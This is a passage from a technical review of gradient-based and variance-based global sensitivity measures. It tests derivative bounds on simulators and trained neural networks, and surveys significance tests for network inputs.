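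Besides upper bounds, gradients can provide lower bounds and estimates of the indices. On the flood model, the derivative-based lower bounds of Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss were very close to the total-effect indices, and for inputs with almost no influence the bounds matched the indices with only 100 sampled points. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* uses gradients to fit an approximation of the model, then computes the indices from the approximation. On the flood model, this gave better estimates than fitting the approximation to the outputs alone.

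Mascaret, a hydraulic simulator of flow along a river, is closer to a neural network in that a reverse-mode version of the code computes all the derivatives in a time that does not depend on the number of inputs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss analysed a model of the river Vienne with 37 independent inputs: 24 friction coefficients, 12 perturbations of the riverbed's slope, and the discharge. The output was the water level. The bounds estimated from 20,000 sampled points were close to zero for 32 inputs. The table shows the other five.

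| Input | Total-effect index | Bound, older constants | Bound, exact constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction at section 11 | 0.456 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Slope at section 11 | 0.293 | 1.84 | 0.288 |
| Discharge | 0.239 | 1.50 | 0.235 |
| Friction at section 12 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Slope at section 12 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |

With exact constants, the bounds discard 34 inputs, keep the right three and rank all five in the table correctly. The older constants rank the most important input, friction at section 11, third and keep the slope at section 12. Sampling error explains why two of the exact bounds are slightly below the indices, since their standard errors are about 0.003.

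The bound and the index agree closely for slope and discharge. These inputs have nearly normal distributions, for which the bound is exact only if the output is linear in the input, so the water level must be close to linear in both. For friction at section 11, the bound is 1.37 times the index. A straight line would give 1.22, and the power of −0.6 in the simpler flood formula would give 1.41. The five indices add up to 1.02, so there is very little interaction. Mascaret is therefore a realistic but easy test. Constantine and Diaz likewise found similar rankings for their piston model and for a smooth formula for an electronic circuit with six inputs.

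### Noise divided by a small step

Not every simulator can supply exact derivatives. Yue and Ökten approximate them by moving one input by h = 0.001 and dividing the change in output by h. They show how badly this can work when the output is noisy, using

f(z) = Σ i·z_i + 10·(z_1·z_2 − z_9·z_10) + k·ε,

where the ten inputs are uniform between −½ and ½ and ε is a fresh standard normal draw at every evaluation. Without the noise, f is linear in each input, so ν_i is exactly 12·T_i and ranks all the inputs correctly.

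Each estimated slope contains the difference between two independent noise terms, divided by h. The difference has a variance of 2k², so the noise adds

2k²/h²

to every mean squared gradient. With k = 0.01, that is 2 × 0.0001/0.000001 = 200. The true values run from 9 to 108, so the estimates run from about 209 to 308. The most important input should appear 12 times as important as the least important one but appears only 1.5 times as important. The noise also adds 0.61 to every gradient upper bound, so screening can no longer discard anything. Yet the noise itself has a variance of 0.0001, compared with 33.5 for the rest of the output.

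The noise adds the same amount to each input's mean squared gradient in expectation, so it doesn't change their expected order, but it does make the estimates less precise. With Yue and Ökten's 20,000 sampled points and k = 0.01, it gives each mean squared gradient a standard error of about 2, which is enough to change the order of the three weakest inputs, whose true values are 9, 9.3 and 12.3. With k = 0.1, the addition is 20,000 and the standard error is about 200, which is more than the full range of the inputs' true values. Yue and Ökten's results fit this calculation. Gradients still ranked most inputs correctly at k = 0.01, but failed to identify the important ones at k = 0.1.

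Longer steps largely avoid the problem. Redrawing one input adds only k² to T_i, because nothing is divided by a small number. Global activity scores were almost unaffected at k = 0.01, and at k = 0.1 they misplaced only inputs 1 and 6. They deteriorated at k = 1 because they still divide by the distance moved, which is sometimes short. Yue and Ökten report that μ*, the mean absolute elementary effect, was at least as robust.

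The exact gradients of a deterministic network do not have this problem, because the same input always produces the same output and the backward pass does not divide a difference between outputs by a small step, which would magnify any error. Finite differences can be inaccurate even for a deterministic network if it uses low precision. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If an output in this range has a slope of 1, a step of 0.001 usually leaves the rounded output unchanged and occasionally moves it by 0.008. The mean of the squared slope estimates is then about 8 instead of 1.

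If a network has fitted random errors in its training labels, the resulting fluctuations are part of f, and ν_i includes them in full even when the gradients are exact.

### The missing node in the power system

Yue and Ökten's other difficult case is a standard model of an electricity grid with 14 nodes. The inputs are the active power at each node, normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, and the output is the voltage at node 9, which an iterative solver computes. Node 4 has the second-largest total-effect index, 0.22, and nodes 6 and 14 have indices of 0.09 and 0.08. But nodes 4, 6, 13 and 14 each account for at most 0.003 per cent of the sum of the mean squared gradients, again estimated with a step of 0.001. Screening by these shares would discard four of the six most important inputs.

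Yue and Ökten attribute the discrepancy to the large variance of the inputs and do not investigate further, so the cause remains open. The gradient upper bound does rule out differences in scale between the inputs that vary as the explanation. For a normal input, ν_i is at least T_i/σ_i². Node 4 has a standard deviation of 23.9, so ν_4 must be at least 0.22·V/571, or 0.00039·V. If ν_4 is no more than 0.003 per cent of the sum, the sum must be at least 13·V. If the voltage were linear in each input, the sum over all the inputs that vary could not exceed 0.64·V, even if each of them had an index of 1.

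Either the estimated slopes at some other node were enormous, or the estimate for node 4 was far below its true value. The solver may be responsible if it occasionally returns a slightly different answer after one input moves by 0.001, because dividing by that step turns a tiny change in voltage into a huge slope for that input alone. Noise of equal size at every evaluation would give all the nodes similar shares. The true slopes could also be steep in some regions, perhaps close to the limit of the power the grid can deliver. Three nodes have their power fixed at zero, so they contribute nothing to V, but their slopes could still enlarge the sum if Yue and Ökten included them.

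Repeating the calculation with several step lengths would help distinguish these explanations. As the step grows, the contribution of occasional solver errors should shrink rapidly, while slopes that are steep over a wide region should hardly change.

The six nodes ranked highest by global activity scores were the same as those ranked highest by total-effect indices, in a slightly different order. Without a backward pass, computing the gradients by finite differences took 150,000 model runs, as many as computing the indices.

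### From 37 inputs to thousands

The largest of these tests has 37 inputs, and only three of them matter much. In an image classifier, the influence may be spread over hundreds of pixels, so a threshold of 5 per cent for each pixel makes little sense. If a classifier with 784 independent input pixels has a mean dimension of 2, the average index is 0.0026, and the threshold could discard the whole image. The relevant quantity is the total effect of all the discarded pixels, which is at most the sum of their indices and therefore at most the sum of their gradient upper bounds. Loose bounds matter more when they are summed. If the indices of 400 pixels sum to 0.05 and each bound is 4.9 times too large, as in the g-function, the bounds sum to 0.24 and the analyst can't justify discarding all 400.

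The overestimates could be larger or smaller for a network. Changing one of the g-function's eight inputs can take the output down one side of a V and up the other. Changing one pixel in an image usually has a small effect, and a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes, so the bound should be tighter for a network. On the other hand, people chose the curves and coefficients of the test formulas, whereas training can leave ripples and steep regions that no one intended. The inputs in all these tests are also independent, unlike pixels.

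A correct global ranking can also fail to describe parts of the input space. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, studied

f(x) = exp(0.7·x_1²·x_2 + 0.3·x_2)

on the unit square. Averaged over the whole square, the mean squared gradient of x_2 is slightly larger than that of x_1. When they divided the square into 10,000 small cells, x_1 came first in 2,187 of them, mostly towards the corner where both inputs are large. With thousands of inputs, there are far more regions in which the order could differ, and it isn't practical to check them all with a grid.

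A trained network also has no formula for its true indices, so the reference values must be estimated. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the standard estimator needs about 31 million network evaluations if it uses 10,000 sampled points. Many of the indices will be so small that their sampling errors are about as large.

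## Computing and testing the mean squared gradient of a trained network

An analyst has to estimate a network's mean squared gradients by averaging over a sample. With backpropagation, this takes little compute even for thousands of inputs. But the inequality T_i ≤ C_i·ν_i holds for the exact mean squared gradient ν_i, and if the estimate is too low, the computed bound may fall below T_i.

### The algorithm

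1. Choose a single output f and a distribution with independent inputs, and find each input's Poincaré constant C_i.
2. Draw N inputs from that distribution.
3. Run the network forwards on each draw to get f, and backwards to get all d partial derivatives g_i.
4. For each input, average g_i² over the N draws to estimate ν_i.
5. Take the sample variance of the N outputs as the estimate of V.
6. Multiply the estimate of ν_i by C_i and divide by the estimate of V.
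7. Bootstrap the result: draw N of the sampled points with replacement, repeat steps 4 to 6 on them, and do this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the 1,000 values is an approximate upper confidence limit.

Step 7 should resample whole points, keeping each gradient with its output, because the numerator and denominator of the ratio are computed from the same draws. Rows of the training data are not suitable draws if the inputs depend on each other. Shuffling each column separately makes the inputs independent and keeps their marginal distributions, but it may produce combinations of inputs that were not in the training data.

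If the slope along an input is roughly normal with mean zero, the relative standard error of the estimated ν_i is √(2/N), or 1.4 per cent for 10,000 draws. If each of 784 pixels has its own 95 per cent upper limit, about 39 of those limits would be too low by chance. When deciding whether to discard a group of pixels, it is better to sum C_i·g_i² over the group at each draw and bootstrap that sum. Pixels with the lowest estimates also tend to be underestimated, so the final limit should come from a fresh sample.

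### Cost

According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all d derivatives at a point takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of f, whatever d is. Estimating all the total-effect indices directly from N draws takes N(d + 1) evaluations, because it redraws one input at a time. For 784 pixels and 10,000 draws, that is 7.85 million evaluations, compared with the equivalent of at most 60,000 for the gradients. Computing the gradients by finite differences would remove this advantage.

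If a small digit classifier runs 100,000 times a second, direct estimation takes 79 seconds, and there is little reason to settle for a bound in return for a 130-fold speedup. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at 1,000 evaluations a second, direct estimation would take 17 days, while computing the gradients would take one minute.

Some methods avoid the factor of d without using gradients. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) sorts an existing sample into bins along each input and compares the output's variance within the bins with its total variance. This method needs only N evaluations, and the paper applies it to models of analog neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. However, it estimates main-effect indices, which can be zero for an input that affects the output. Similar methods for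 total-effect indices need far more samples.

Their bootstrap problem also affects gradients. With so many inputs, the whole sample may not fit in memory, and resampling it means going through it repeatedly. For mean squared gradients, one can instead store only the averages of g_i², f and f² for each of, say, 100 batches, and resample the batches.

### Rare steep gradients

Kucherenko and Iooss tested the bound on a polynomial with four inputs, and the estimates fell below the true indices only with fewer than 30 draws. A classifier can require many more draws. Suppose an input is uniform on [0, 1], and f is flat except in the middle, where it rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/2,000. The slope on the rise is 2,000, so ν is also 2,000, and the exact bound on the total-effect index is 811.

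With 1,000 draws, there is a 61 per cent chance that none lands on the rise. The estimate of ν is then zero, which leads the analyst to discard the function's only input. In the other 39 per cent of samples, the estimate is at least twice the true value. The estimator is right on average, but no sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true value. The redraw formula gives T to within about 3 per cent with 1,000 pairs of points, because half of all redraws cross the rise.

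The bootstrap cannot reveal the problem, because resampling 1,000 zeros always gives zero. If none of the N draws has a slope above a limit fixed in advance, the probability of such a slope could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. If L is the largest possible slope, these slopes could add up to about 3L²/N to ν. Here that is 12,000, which is above the true value but makes the bound even looser.

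An underestimate can lead to discarding an input that matters, so it is worth checking the discarded inputs by redrawing them all together at each sampled point and applying the redraw formula to the group. This estimates the group's total effect without gradients and takes only N further evaluations, however many inputs the group contains.

### The network and the data

So far f has been the network itself. Scientists often want to know instead about the relation that produced the data,

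Y = f_0(X) + ε,

where f_0 is unknown and ε is random noise. The bootstrap above measures only the error from sampling inputs. It says nothing about how the network would differ if the training data or the initial weights had been different.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings of the claim that an input is irrelevant. Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from two identical thermometers but uses only the first. Its gradients correctly show that it ignores the second. In the data, however, both readings are associated with demand, and neither adds information about demand once the other is known. Changing a reading by hand would not affect demand. A larger sample of gradients cannot establish any of these three facts about the readings and demand.

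Even with independent inputs and very accurate predictions, the network's gradients may be far from those of f_0. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024) give the example of a sawtooth function in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*. A ReLU network with at most L hidden layers of three units each can produce a sawtooth of height 1 whose slope is 2^L or −2^L almost everywhere. With L = 10, the slope has magnitude 1,024. Adding a thousandth of this sawtooth to a network changes no prediction by more than 0.001, but if the input had no effect before, its mean squared gradient rises from 0 to 1.05, about the same as for a straight line with slope 1.

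Total effects are much more stable. Write T_i(f) for the total effect of input i in f. As before, it is the mean square of f minus its average over x_i, and subtracting that average cannot increase a function's mean square. Applying this to the difference between the network and f_0 gives

|√T_i(f) − √T_i(f_0)| ≤ √E[(f(X) − f_0(X))²].

Close predictions therefore do ensure close total effects, provided that they are close over the whole distribution of independent inputs. Combining this with the gradient bound gives

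√T_i(f_0) ≤ √(C_i·ν_i) + √E[(f(X) − f_0(X))²],

where ν_i comes from the network. The mean squared error on test data can replace the last expectation, since it also includes the noise and so is larger on average. An analyst can thus use a network's gradients to screen the inputs of f_0, even if the two functions have quite different slopes.

### Horel and Giesecke's test

A significance test asks a stricter question, whether an input has any effect on f_0 at all. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test the null hypothesis

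λ_j = ∫ (∂f_0/∂x_j)² dμ(x) = 0,

where μ is a set of positive weights over the input space. If μ is the input distribution, λ_j is the mean squared gradient of f_0. For a linear f_0, the hypothesis is simply that the coefficient of x_j is zero. The test statistic uses the fitted network f_n in place of f_0 and averages over the n training examples:

λ̂_j = (1/n)·Σ (∂f_n/∂x_j)².

An irrelevant input almost never gets a statistic of exactly zero, so the test needs to know how large the statistic can be by chance. Under the null hypothesis, f_0 has no slope along x_j, and the whole slope of the network is estimation error. Horel and Giesecke show that this error, multiplied by

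r_n = (n/log n)^((d+1)/(2(2d+1))),

converges in distribution to a random function h*, the point at which a certain Gaussian process over a class of functions reaches its maximum. It follows that

r_n²·λ̂_j → E_X[(∂h*/∂x_j)²],

where the average is over the inputs and the limit is still random. The rate is slow. With eight inputs and 100,000 examples, r_n is only about 11, whereas the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters would be √n, or 316.

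To compute the limit, they expand h* in basis functions such as sines and cosines. Its distribution is that of

B²·Σ (α_k²/d_k⁴)·χ_k² / Σ (χ_k²/d_k²),

where the χ_k² are independent chi-square variables, α_k is the factor that differentiation along x_j brings out of the k-th basis function, and d_k increases with that function's roughness. B is an upper limit on the size of f_0 and its derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2. Simulating this ratio many times gives the critical value.

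The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, trained with squared loss. The number of units must grow with n, but not too fast, and the sums of the absolute weights must stay bounded. The inputs must have a density that is positive everywhere on a box, and training must come close enough to the best fit. The limit B also applies to the fitted networks, which prevents them from forming ever finer sawteeth. Horel and Giesecke exclude deeper networks because the known bounds on their complexity are too weak for the proof.

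B is unknown in practice, and too large a value makes the test miss real effects. The paper therefore adds several pure-noise inputs, refits the network, and chooses B from the largest statistic among the noise inputs.

### Simulation and house prices

Their simulation has eight independent inputs, uniform on [−1, 1], and

Y = 8 + 0.1·x_7 + cos(x_4) + x_1² + exp(x_5·x_6) + x_2·x_3 + ε,

where ε has a standard deviation of 0.01 and x_8 has no effect. They fitted 25 hidden units to 100,000 examples and reached a mean squared test error of 0.00031, compared with 0.35 for a linear model. For comparison, they also refitted the network without each input in turn and recorded the increase in loss. The exact values of ν_i and T_i in the table follow from the formula.

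| Input | Statistic | Exact ν_i | Increase in loss without the input | Exact T_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| x_2 or x_3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| x_4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| x_5 or x_6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| x_7 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.0033 |
| x_8 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0.000003 | 0 |

The network's gradients are accurate here, so the sawtooth problem did not arise. The increase in loss is close to the total effect T_i because T_i is the smallest squared error that a model without x_i can achieve. The mean squared gradient exaggerates the influence of x_1, ranking it first when it is only fifth by total effect. Horel and Giesecke write instead that the increase in loss discounts the influence of x_1.

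Horel and Giesecke then ran the test on 250 simulated data sets at the 5 per cent level. It detected all seven relevant inputs every time, while a t-test in a linear model reliably detected only x_7. But the test also declared the irrelevant input x_8 significant in 35 per cent of the data sets. A second version, which computes the limit using 500 random networks in place of the class of functions, never declared x_8 significant, and they call its performance perfect. A correct test should reject for x_8 in about 12 of the 250 data sets, and zero rejections would be extremely unlikely, so the first version rejects far too often and the second too rarely. Neither error matters much in this example, because the weakest relevant input has a statistic 2,400 times that of x_8.

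Screening requires no test here. Substituting the statistic for x_8 and the test error into the inequality for √T_i(f_0) shows that the total-effect index of x_8 in the data-generating function is at most about 0.001.

Horel and Giesecke also analysed 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. They fitted a network with 150 hidden units to the logarithm of the price, using 68 standardised inputs. The largest statistics were 1.64 for the last sale price, 1.62 for the area of the land and 1.34 for the month of sale. The house's floor area came tenth, with 0.057. Only four inputs, all measures of median price changes, were not significant at the 5 per cent level. Their statistics were below 0.00005.

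With this much data even a tiny effect is detectable, so finding 64 of 68 inputs significant is not very informative. The root mean squared slope of 1.16 for the month is also suspicious. A constant slope of that size would change the log price by 1.16 over one standard deviation, about three and a half months, which is enough to triple a price or cut it to a third. (If the log price was standardised too, the change would be 1.16 standard deviations.) Steep local slopes in the network probably account for much of this result. Horel and Giesecke attribute it to the seasons, but seasonal demand is hardly that strong.

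Dependence among the inputs is another problem. The ten largest statistics include those for a property's total assessed value, its land value and the value of its improvements. If the total is the sum of the other two, as the names suggest, the inputs do not have a positive density over a box, and the data cannot determine the slopes of f_0 in these three inputs separately.

### Permutation and Bayesian tests

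Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use the same statistic but estimate its null distribution by retraining the network instead of using the theoretical limit. They shuffle the values of input j across the examples, which breaks any link with the output, then train a new network and compute its mean squared gradient. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of the resulting statistics that exceed the original. The test works for any architecture with computable derivatives and accounts for variation from training. In simulations with one or two hidden layers, the false positive rate was between 2 and 6 per cent at the 5 per cent level.

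Shuffling also removes the correlation between input j and the other inputs. A network trained on correlated inputs can assign some of one input's effect to another, but it can't do this after shuffling, so the shuffled statistics are too small. With eight inputs, the false positive rate was 9 per cent when the average absolute correlation was 0.13 and 32 per cent when it was 0.60.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since 500 repetitions for each of 784 pixels would mean 392,000 training runs. Even then, 500 repetitions are too few to produce very small p-values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends adding 1 to both the count of larger statistics and the number of repetitions, which keeps the false positive rate at or below its stated level. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/501, or about 0.002. Dividing a 5 per cent significance level among 784 pixels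 requires p-values of about 0.00006, and so at least 15,679 repetitions for each pixel.

Mandel and Barnett's second test checks whether the slope along an input is constant. This matters for ranking inputs because curvature can distort the ranking. The test detected quadratic and cubic effects in every simulation, a sine effect in 86 per cent and an absolute-value effect in 94 per cent. On data from 544 concussion assessments, it gave no evidence of nonlinearity in the effects of headache and dizziness on a total symptom score. This result is correct because the score is a sum that includes both symptoms.

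Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, fit one Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, and draw many sets of weights from it. This avoids both the limit theorem and the retraining for each input. Each set of weights gives a slope at a given data point. The evidence for the null hypothesis is the probability that a slope's estimated density is no higher than the density at zero. If the slopes are normally distributed, this is the same calculation as a two-sided p-value. The method allows deep networks and can test an input at a single point.

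On a much noisier version of Horel and Giesecke's function, the evidence for irrelevance was 0.64 for x_8 and at most 0.03 for x_1 to x_6. For the weak input x_7 it was 0.28, which is inconclusive. In simulations with 100 inputs, 50 of them relevant, the method classified every input correctly with 10,000 examples but made mistakes with 1,000. The simulated data came from networks similar in size to the fitted one, which probably helped.

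Liu and colleagues judge an input over the whole distribution by the median of the evidence at the individual points, so an input that matters on fewer than half of the draws can look irrelevant. With a standard normal input, ReLU(x − 0.5) is flat on 69 per cent of draws, so the median would favour irrelevance even though x alone determines the output. The mean squared gradient is 0.31 and would detect this dependence. The Bayesian calculation also approximates the weights as independent normal variables, and its evidence values have no guaranteed false positive rate.

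### Tests for deep networks

Fan and colleagues deal with the sawtooth by smoothing the fitted network along the input under test. The derivative of the smoothed function depends only on the network's values within a distance h, so a prediction error of size e causes a slope error of order e/h. Their statistic averages exp(t·slope) − 1 for one or more values of t. Unlike the mean slope, it does not vanish when positive and negative slopes cancel. They assume that a few hidden factors explain most of the dependence among the inputs, and test whether an input adds anything once those factors are known.

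In a nonlinear simulation with 400 inputs and 512 examples, the three versions of this test had false positive rates of 8 to 15 per cent with h = 0.1, above the nominal 5 per cent. With h = 2, the rates fell to between 5 and 8 per cent, but the tests detected only 70–95 per cent of real effects, down from 88–100 per cent.

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) estimates a small number of weighted sums through which the inputs act, then tests whether an input's weights in all of them are zero, rather than testing slopes. The test statistic has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sums, so the test requires no retraining. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) tests inputs of deep ReLU classifiers by measuring how the output changes when an input changes,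 also without gradients.

With hundreds of inputs, analysts often prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, does this with only two training runs, however many inputs there are. The method splits the data in half, trains a network on each half and sums the signed gradients for each input. For an irrelevant input, the two sums are equally likely to agree or disagree in sign. An input's score is the smaller of the two sums in absolute value, with a minus sign if they disagree. The number of scores below −u then estimates how many irrelevant inputs have scores above u, and the method uses the lowest cut-off at which the estimated share of false discoveries is acceptable.

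The theory allows almost any architecture after a fully connected first layer, and training can stop at any step fixed in advance. But the input distribution must stay the same under any rotation that leaves the relevant directions unchanged, which rules out discrete inputs and many patterns of correlation. In simulations with 500 normally distributed inputs, half of them relevant, a standard five-layer network trained on 2,000 examples found 83 per cent of the relevant inputs, with a false discovery rate of 7.5 per cent against a target of 10 per cent. It found only 19 per cent of the relevant inputs when trained on 1,000 examples.

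The method needs signed gradients because squared gradients would be positive for irrelevant inputs too. Sawaya points out that averaging signed gradients can miss symmetric effects such as x². In Horel and Giesecke's test function, the mean gradient is zero for all the relevant inputs except x_7, the least important of them.

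## Experiments that compare gradients with variance-based measures in neural networks

In Horel and Giesecke's simulation, the input with the largest mean squared gradient in a trained eight-input network ranked only fifth by total effect. Few published experiments compare the two measures on larger networks, although *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends the mean squared gradient as a scalable alternative to a full variance-based analysis under suitable assumptions. Most studies of trained networks compute gradients or total-effect indices but not both.

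### Both measures on one digit classifier

In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) trained a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units to 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and applied several sensitivity measures to its 784 input pixels. They used 1,000 samples for the mean squared gradient, 300 for the total-effect index and 50 for Morris's elementary effects on a four-level grid. They then ranked the pixels by each measure and tested how accurately the digits could be classified using only the top 84 pixels, the top 184, and so on.

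In Sadeghi and Matwin's experiment, total-effect indices did well, as did both of Morris's statistics, μ* and the standard deviation of the elementary effects. They report "substantial inconsistency" for the mean squared gradient. The methods differed most for the top 84 pixels and hardly at all for the top 684. Sadeghi and Matwin give no rank correlation between the measures, so one can't tell from the experiment how closely their pixel rankings agree.

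Both successful methods move a pixel a long way across its range. If the network is flat in some places and steep in others, such moves should work better than derivatives. But estimation error could also explain the result. Sadeghi and Matwin found the same inconsistency when they estimated the total-effect index with the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST), which varies the inputs at different frequencies and computes the indices from the output's spectrum. FAST and the redraw method estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate here. The estimate of the mean squared gradient may also have been inaccurate, particularly since SALib, the software they used, computes it from short finite differences rather than by backpropagation.

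Classification accuracy is also a questionable way to judge a total-effect ranking, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The 84 pixels with the largest indices may lie close together, while the top pixels from a less accurate ranking might be spread across the image and give better classification.

The comparison would take little computation on a smaller network. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) reports total-effect indices for a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements through ten hidden units. The calculation used 65,536 quasi-random points, which fill the input space more evenly than random ones. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. A network retrained on these three and insulin reached about 80 per cent test accuracy, compared with 82.5 per cent for all eight inputs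 and 69 per cent for the other four. The last figure is poor, since always predicting no diabetes would be correct for about 65 per cent of the patients in the standard dataset with these eight columns.

Miao and Matveev did not compute average gradients for this network. For a larger image classifier, they switched to small changes in single pixels, and they describe total-effect indices as practically impossible to compute for such models. This claim is too strong, because Hahn and colleagues had already estimated these indices for networks with 3,072 inputs.

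### Networks trained on functions with known indices

Hahn and colleagues, in their 2022 study, began with a standard test case called the Ishigami function,

f(x) = sin(x_1) + 7·sin²(x_2) + 0.1·x_3⁴·sin(x_1),

whose three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. They trained networks with hidden layers of 300 and 50 units on 48,000 examples. The true mean dimension is 1.24. Over 20 repetitions, the ReLU networks gave an average of 1.241 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and tanh networks gave similar results. About 200 examples were enough for the estimate to come close to the true value, and adding seven inputs with no effect on the output made little difference.

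They did not compute gradients, but the exact values for the function itself are easy to work out. The Poincaré constant is 4 for each input, and V is 13.84.

| Input | Total-effect index | Mean squared gradient | Gradient upper bound | Weighted upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.56 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| x_2 | 0.44 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| x_3 | 0.24 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

The mean squared gradient ranks the most important input last. Differences in scale don't explain this, because all three inputs have the same distribution. Over the input range, sin(x_1) completes one cycle and sin²(x_2) completes two, so the mean squared slope of the x_2 term is four times as large relative to the term's variance. The fourth power of x_3 is steep near the ends of the range, which raises the mean squared gradient for x_3. Weighting the gradients correctly moves x_3 to last place but still ranks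 x_2 above x_1. A network that learned this function and its slopes perfectly would therefore have accurate total-effect indices but a misleading gradient ranking. The gradient bounds are this loose even though interactions contribute little (the mean dimension is 1.24).

Hahn and colleagues next asked where in a network the interactions arise. In the ReLU networks trained on the Ishigami function, the average mean dimension of the first layer's units was 1.008 before the activation function, close to the exact value of 1 for a weighted sum, and 1.189 after it. In an untrained network with random weights and 200 standard normal inputs, the output had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU units and 1.05 with tanh units.

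Their third test used Level E, a simulator with 12 independent inputs that predicts the radiation dose from an underground store of nuclear waste. A ReLU network trained on 50,000 runs explained 97.4 per cent of the output's variance. Its largest total-effect indices were 0.66 for the flow rate of a stream and 0.63 for the speed of water through the first layer of rock. The 12 indices in their table add up to about 2.0, although they give the mean dimension as 2.10. Their values agree with earlier analyses of the simulator itself.

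This agreement is closer than the network's accuracy alone guarantees. The network leaves 2.6 per cent of the output variance unexplained, which corresponds to a root mean squared error of 0.16 standard deviations of the output. By the earlier inequality between prediction error and total effects, an input with an index of 0.01 in the network could have an index as high as about 0.07 in the simulator, and the input with an index of 0.63 in the network could have one anywhere from 0.40 to 0.91.

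### Mean dimensions of image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen had applied the same measure to a digit classifier in 2020. Their network had one convolutional layer with 28 filters, a pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 128 ReLU units, and it classified 98.5 per cent of the test images correctly. They tested 13 input distributions, drawing each of the 784 pixels independently in every case. One distribution made each pixel black or white at random, and another chose its shade of grey uniformly at random. The other 11 drew each pixel from the values it takes in real images. One of these used images of all the digits, and the other ten used images of a single digit each.

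The mean dimensions of the ten logits ranged from 1.35 to 1.92 across all 13 distributions. When the mean dimension D is below 2, interactions account for at most a fraction D − 1 of the variance. Main effects therefore account for at least 65 per cent of the variance at the lowest mean dimension, but this lower bound falls to 8 per cent at the highest.

The results for the class probabilities were less stable. With pixels drawn from real images, the mean dimensions ranged from 2.8 to 36. With black-and-white noise and uniform grey, the estimates for the digit 1 were 936 and 4,109, both above the maximum of 784 for a function of 784 inputs. Hoyt and Owen attribute these impossible values to the tiny variance of that probability under those two distributions. The gradient upper bound divides by the same variance, so it would be just as hard to estimate in those cases.

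Hoyt and Owen also mapped the indices pixel by pixel. With pixels drawn from images of zeros, the main-effect and total-effect maps for the probability of a zero differ mostly in a bright spot just left of centre. The spot is also bright in the maps for 2 and 8, which suggests that the network uses it to tell these digits from a zero. It is fainter in the maps for the logits, so the conversion to probabilities creates part of the interaction. Hoyt and Owen liken the main-effect map to a gradient, except that the map is global in range. The mean squared gradient is closer to the total-effect map, because it also includes slopes that depend on other pixels.

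This network would suit a direct test of the gradient bound. The sum of C_i·ν_i/V over all pixels is an upper bound on the mean dimension, and dividing it by the mean dimension would show how loose the bound is on average. Of the 13 distributions, only uniform grey permits this calculation, because the others restrict pixels to discrete values and so have no finite Poincaré constant.

Hahn and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, and the much deeper DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They used the loss for the correct class as the output and estimated each pixel's marginal total effect from 20,000 copied pixel values. Pixels near the image border mattered least in all three networks, and the unimportant border was widest for LeNet-5.

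They then added a layer that turns principal components back into pixels, and estimated the mean dimension in terms of the components. It was 2.97 for LeNet-5 (test error 29.6 per cent), 5.55 for DenseNet-121 (21.6 per cent) and 7.91 for ResNet-101 (19.2 per cent). Within the ResNet family, the mean dimension rose from 6.1 with 18 layers to 7.7 with 50 and then levelled off, and the test error stopped improving at the same depth. During training, the mean dimension rose and then stabilised.

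These values aren't comparable with Hoyt and Owen's 1.35 to 1.92, because the output, the images and the inputs all differ. They also aren't strictly mean dimensions. Some layers of LeNet-5 have averages as low as 0.79, but a mean dimension can't be below 1 when the inputs are independent, so the principal components must still depend on one another.

### Mean dimension and overfitting

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most encouraging evidence for gradients, although it does not mention the gradient bound. The researchers measured the mean dimension of networks of increasing size, setting each input to −1 or 1 at random to avoid modelling real images. The mean dimension peaked at about the size at which a network can first fit all its training labels, where the test error often peaks too. They found this with a two-layer tanh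 network on MNIST, with 20 per cent of the training labels corrupted, and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 15 per cent corrupted.

The peak stayed in the same place whether the inputs came from normal distributions, uniform distributions or the training data. Binary and standard normal inputs, which have the same mean and variance, gave identical curves. Near the peak, a large share of the central pixels had high total effects. In smaller and larger networks, the high total effects were concentrated in fewer pixels. Networks with a high mean dimension were more likely to misclassify images after the signs of randomly chosen pixels were flipped.

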